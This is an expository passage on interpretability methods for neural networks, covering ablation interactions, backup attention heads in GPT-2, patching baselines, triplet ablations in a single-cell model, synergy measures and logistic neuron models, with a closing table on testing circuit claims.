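Backups and units that the output needs together can give three-way interactions of the same sign. If any one of three units is enough, removing one or two has no effect and removing all three has an effect, E(ABC), of 1, so the interaction is +1. If the output needs all three, every removal has an effect of 1. The prediction from the single and pair effects is then 3 − 3 = 0, and the interaction is again +1. The single and pair effects show which case applies.

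Real language models have backup components that compensate when others are removed. For example, GPT-2 small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads called name movers help it produce the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

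Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, output gradients and single-ablation effects. In that case, a model of the activation distribution can't distinguish them either, because it uses only the activations. The difference appears when we remove the primary heads and then measure what each remaining head does.

Their method ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows after this removal. The growth in a head's effect on the output equals the sum of its interactions, of every order, with the removed heads. The ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly below chance. The backups therefore respond specifically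 to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

### How the baseline changes the answer

An analyst can also replace an activation with its average instead of zero, or with its value on another input, which is called activation patching. Suppose the output is the product of two units, both equal to 1 and each with an average of 0.5. Replacing them with zero gives an interaction of −1. Replacing them with their averages gives single effects of 0.5, a joint effect of 0.75 and an interaction of −0.25. The function is the same, but the interaction is a quarter as large because each unit changes by half as much. For a product of three such units, the three-way interaction would be an eighth as large.

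*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured a three-way interaction between groups of attention heads. It was 0.319 with averages as the baseline and 0.601 with zeros, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. For comparison, replacing the primary heads with averages lowered the model's preference for one name over another by about 0.304. This is direct evidence that three groups of heads can interact functionally in ways that their pairwise interactions don't account for, but it doesn't identify three individual heads that interact.

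The result of patching also depends on its direction. An analyst can put an activation from a different prompt into a normal run, or one from the normal run into a run on the different prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two results differ by an interaction between the patched component and the signals that bypass it. The interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component and the bypassing signals, and on how nonlinearly the later layers respond. It is zero if they respond linearly over that range.

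They used both directions to rank attention heads by importance. On a grammar task where the two prompts differ by one word, the rankings correlated at 0.996. On the task of naming the right person, where the prompts are less similar, the correlation was 0.509 for GPT-2 small and 0.15 for GPT-2 medium. An ablation interaction therefore depends on both the network and the chosen comparison.

Individual effects can also poorly predict the effect of a large group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small did less damage than patching only the 26 in the known circuit for this task. Some of the other heads, when left unpatched, must have made the damaged circuit's output worse.

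Zamuner and De Los Rios (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks based classifiers for categorical inputs*, expanded a classifier's outputs into terms for single inputs, pairs and larger groups. They faced a similar ambiguity, because different sets of coefficients can describe the same function. They therefore had to choose a reference before interpreting the coefficients, and chose one that moves as much as possible into the low-order terms. The coefficients also depend on how the units are coded, as interaction coefficients do. For example, AND is the single product x₁x₂ when units take values of 0 and 1, but with values of ±1 it also has single-unit terms, each as large as the pair term.

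### Triplet ablations in a model of cells

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) is one of the few studies to ablate features three at a time. It tested eight triplets of SAE latents in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. For each triplet, Kendiukhov removed each latent alone, each pair, and all three together, then measured the effects on latents in layer 17 across 200 cells. Each effect was calculated as a difference in means divided by a standard deviation.

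The joint effect of all three latents in a triplet averaged 0.59 of the sum of their single effects, compared with 0.74 for pairs. Among 5,000 measured combinations of a triplet and an affected latent, 94.1% were subadditive, 5.8% additive and seven, or 0.14%, superadditive. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases with the number of latents, and that the model has no higher-order logic gates.

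These figures compare the joint effect with single effects only, so they don't separate three-way interactions from pairwise ones. If every pair in a triplet has a ratio of R and all effects have the same sign, the single and pair removals predict a three-way ratio of 2R − 1. For R = 0.74, this is 0.48, which is lower than the measured 0.59. The prediction is below the measured ratio in all eight triplets. The joint effects are therefore larger than predicted, and the fall from 0.74 to 0.59 isn't evidence of additional three-way redundancy. This is only a rough check because it uses ratios averaged over many affected latents.

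A low superadditive count doesn't rule out logic gates either. A three-input AND has a ratio of one third when all its inputs are on, so this test would classify it as subadditive.

The label "redundancy" is also uncertain. Pure backups would make the effects superadditive, as they do in GPT-2. The latents came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so an early one may act through a later one, which would make the effects subadditive without any duplication. A ceiling on the effects would also make them subadditive.

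The study tested only eight triplets of latents, each with one latent from each of three layers. Each layer's dictionary has 4,608 latents, so about 98 billion triplets are possible. Seven of the eight contained latents from the same biological pathway, which made them especially likely to overlap. The only triplet that combined two pathways produced four of the seven superadditive cases. All the cells came from a single cell line. The study shows that the effects of related latents in one model often aren't additive, but it can't establish how common three-way interactions are in Geneformer, let alone in language models.

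### Synergy between attention heads

Synergy is the information about a target that units carry only jointly. It connects the two kinds of interaction because the target can be something the network computes. Two heads can be synergistic about a third variable even if they are independent of each other, just as the two inputs of an XOR are synergistic about its output. A claim about a pair's synergy therefore involves at least three variables.

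Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families. They used attention heads as the units in every model except DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they used experts (subnetworks that the model selects for each token). The models generated 100-token responses to prompts on tasks such as grammar, arithmetic and emotional understanding. At each token, the researchers recorded the length of each unit's output vector.

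For every pair of units, they then measured how much the pair's current values reveal about its values at the next token. Their synergy score counts information available only from the two units jointly, both now and at the next token. Their redundancy score counts information that each unit carries separately at both times. They averaged each score over all pairs that include a given unit, ranked the units by each score, and subtracted one rank from the other.

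Middle layers had the highest synergy relative to redundancy, and early and late layers had the lowest. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

Removing units in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' output probabilities more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random or redundant heads. In a small mathematics model, reinforcement learning worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated only the redundant half or a random half. The choice of heads made no such difference in supervised training.

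These interventions are good evidence that the highly ranked units matter, but not that synergy is the reason. Heads in the middle layers tend to rank much higher, and they might be important for other reasons. Comparing the highly ranked heads with random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations. To test for interaction, we would also need to remove heads individually and together, and check whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the individual effects.

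*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) points out that the score reflects synergy within pairs, not the full higher-order structure. Rosas was also an author of the original study. This limitation would matter if a target were the parity of three independent heads, because any two heads would carry no information about it, while all three together would determine it. The full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources, and a model has hundreds of heads. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by averaging the same kind of pairwise scores, so it has the same limitation.

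Synergy doesn't require an interaction in either of the senses used so far. Suppose a target is the sum of two independent standard Gaussian units and Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. Each unit carries 0.29 bits about the target, and together they carry 0.79 bits. A common rule sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two single-unit values, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. The distribution is exactly pairwise, and the units' effects on the target add. High synergy in the middle layers could therefore come from heads that contribute separately to the same sum.

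The amount of synergy also depends on the definition of redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give a formula that takes the smaller value separately for each outcome of the target, while Riedl and Rosas say the study used the simpler rule from the example. The simpler rule gives an upper bound on redundancy, and therefore on synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also acknowledge that the length of a head's output doesn't capture its direction, so the analysis would treat two completely different outputs of the same length as the same activation.

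*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computed scores for triplets of heads in three models. Every triplet score was negative, which the paper interprets as redundancy in early layers. This agrees with the layer profile above, but the scores use an approximation that replaces the original measure with mutual information between heads. They measure shared information in the activations, not the effect of removing heads.

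### A neuron with only direct dependencies

So far, this section has discussed functions of whole networks. In *Simple low-dimensional computations explain variability in neuronal activity*, Lynn (2025) asks the same question about single nerve cells: does a cell's response require interactions between its inputs?

Let y be 1 when the cell is active and 0 when it is silent, and let x₁ to xₙ be its inputs, also coded 0 and 1. Lynn keeps the measured average of y and of each product yxᵢ, then finds the response rule with the largest entropy for y given the inputs. As in the Ising model, each average contributes one term to the exponent, which gives

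P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ wᵢxᵢ))

This is exactly a logistic neuron, a standard artificial unit with a bias b and one weight per input. Its log-odds are a weighted sum with no products of inputs, so it is the minimal model with only direct dependencies. The inputs can interact with each other at any order, because the argument concerns only how the cell responds to them.

Any other activation function implies interactions between inputs in this sense. For example, suppose a cell is active with probability 10% when both inputs are off, 30% when one is on and 50% when both are on. Each input adds 20 percentage points, so there is no interaction in the probabilities. But the log-odds are −2.20, −0.85 and 0, which gives an interaction of 0 + 2 × 0.85 − 2.20 = −0.50. Conversely, a logistic neuron with a bias of −3 and two weights of 2 has no interaction in its log-odds but an interaction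 of 0.24 in its probability. For the same reason, an ablation study of a language model can reach different conclusions depending on whether it measures probabilities or the scores from which the model calculates them.

Lynn applied the model to recordings from mice and from the worm *C. elegans*. For each cell, the method repeatedly added the input that most reduced uncertainty about that cell's activity. It stopped once the model could predict the cell's correlations with all remaining cells to within measurement error.

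| Recording | Cells recorded | Inputs needed by the median cell | Variability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| *C. elegans* brain | 128 | 5 | 62% |

Results for the visual cortex were nearly the same when the mouse saw a grey screen. The last column is a fraction of the cell's total entropy, including any random noise, whereas the pairwise share is a fraction of the dependence. In the mouse recordings, noise and interactions between inputs together account for less than 10% of the entropy. In the worm, they account for 38%, and the analysis can't separate the two.

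The model also predicted how often a hippocampal cell was active together with two, three or four other cells. Only 0.15% of the predictions for two other cells fell outside the measurement error, as did 0.11% for three and 0.08% for four. The decline may be partly because larger groups are active together less often, which makes their rates harder to measure and the test weaker.

A good prediction doesn't establish that the cell computes this way. The method selects inputs by correlation, not wiring, so a selected cell may be correlated with the output cell only because they share a cause. Lynn acknowledges this and shows that the method recovers the true couplings if the population follows an Ising model. Without that assumption, confirming the inferred weights would require changing an input cell's activity and measuring the output cell's response.

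A network of such simple neurons can still compute functions with strong interactions. For example, three neurons can compute XOR if one computes OR, another computes AND, and the third switches on when the first is on and the second is off. Logistic neurons with large weights can do each of these steps almost exactly. Finding only direct dependencies in every unit therefore doesn't rule out interactions in the function the whole network computes.

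### From an activation model to a circuit

Researchers who propose a circuit claim that certain components together cause a behaviour. An activation model can help them choose which components to test. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 487,344 triplets, and a dictionary of 16,000 SAE latents forms about 680 billion. Testing only strongly dependent groups could make the number manageable, but it would miss groups such as the independent inputs to an AND gate.

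The fitted distribution could also help design the intervention by supplying replacement values that are plausible given the other activations. Setting one of two strongly correlated units to zero may create a combination of activations that the network never encounters, and its response to that combination may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

| Claim | Evidence from an activation model | Intervention to test it |
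|---|---|---|
| A affects B | a coupling between A and B | change A, hold other influences on B fixed, and see whether B changes |
| A and B share a cause | their coupling disappears when the model includes the cause | change the cause, then change A alone; B should respond only to the first change |
| B is a backup for A | possibly none | compare the effect of removing B before and after removing A |
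| A, B and C act jointly on an output | a higher-order interaction that includes the output, or possibly none | remove every single unit, every pair and all three |

Strong couplings between all three pairs in a group of three components don't establish a three-way interaction. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) notes that a pairwise graph can't distinguish one irreducible three-way effect from three separate pairwise effects. The ablation test separates these cases by subtracting the effect predicted from removing components singly and in pairs. It takes eight runs per input, including one with nothing removed.

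The analyst should choose the output scale before running the test and repeat the test with a second baseline. The interaction should also appear on inputs the analyst didn't use to find the triplet, and it should be larger than in control triplets from the same layers with similar activity rates. If it appears only when the activations are set to zero, the network is probably responding to unusual states, and the circuit claim would need other evidence.
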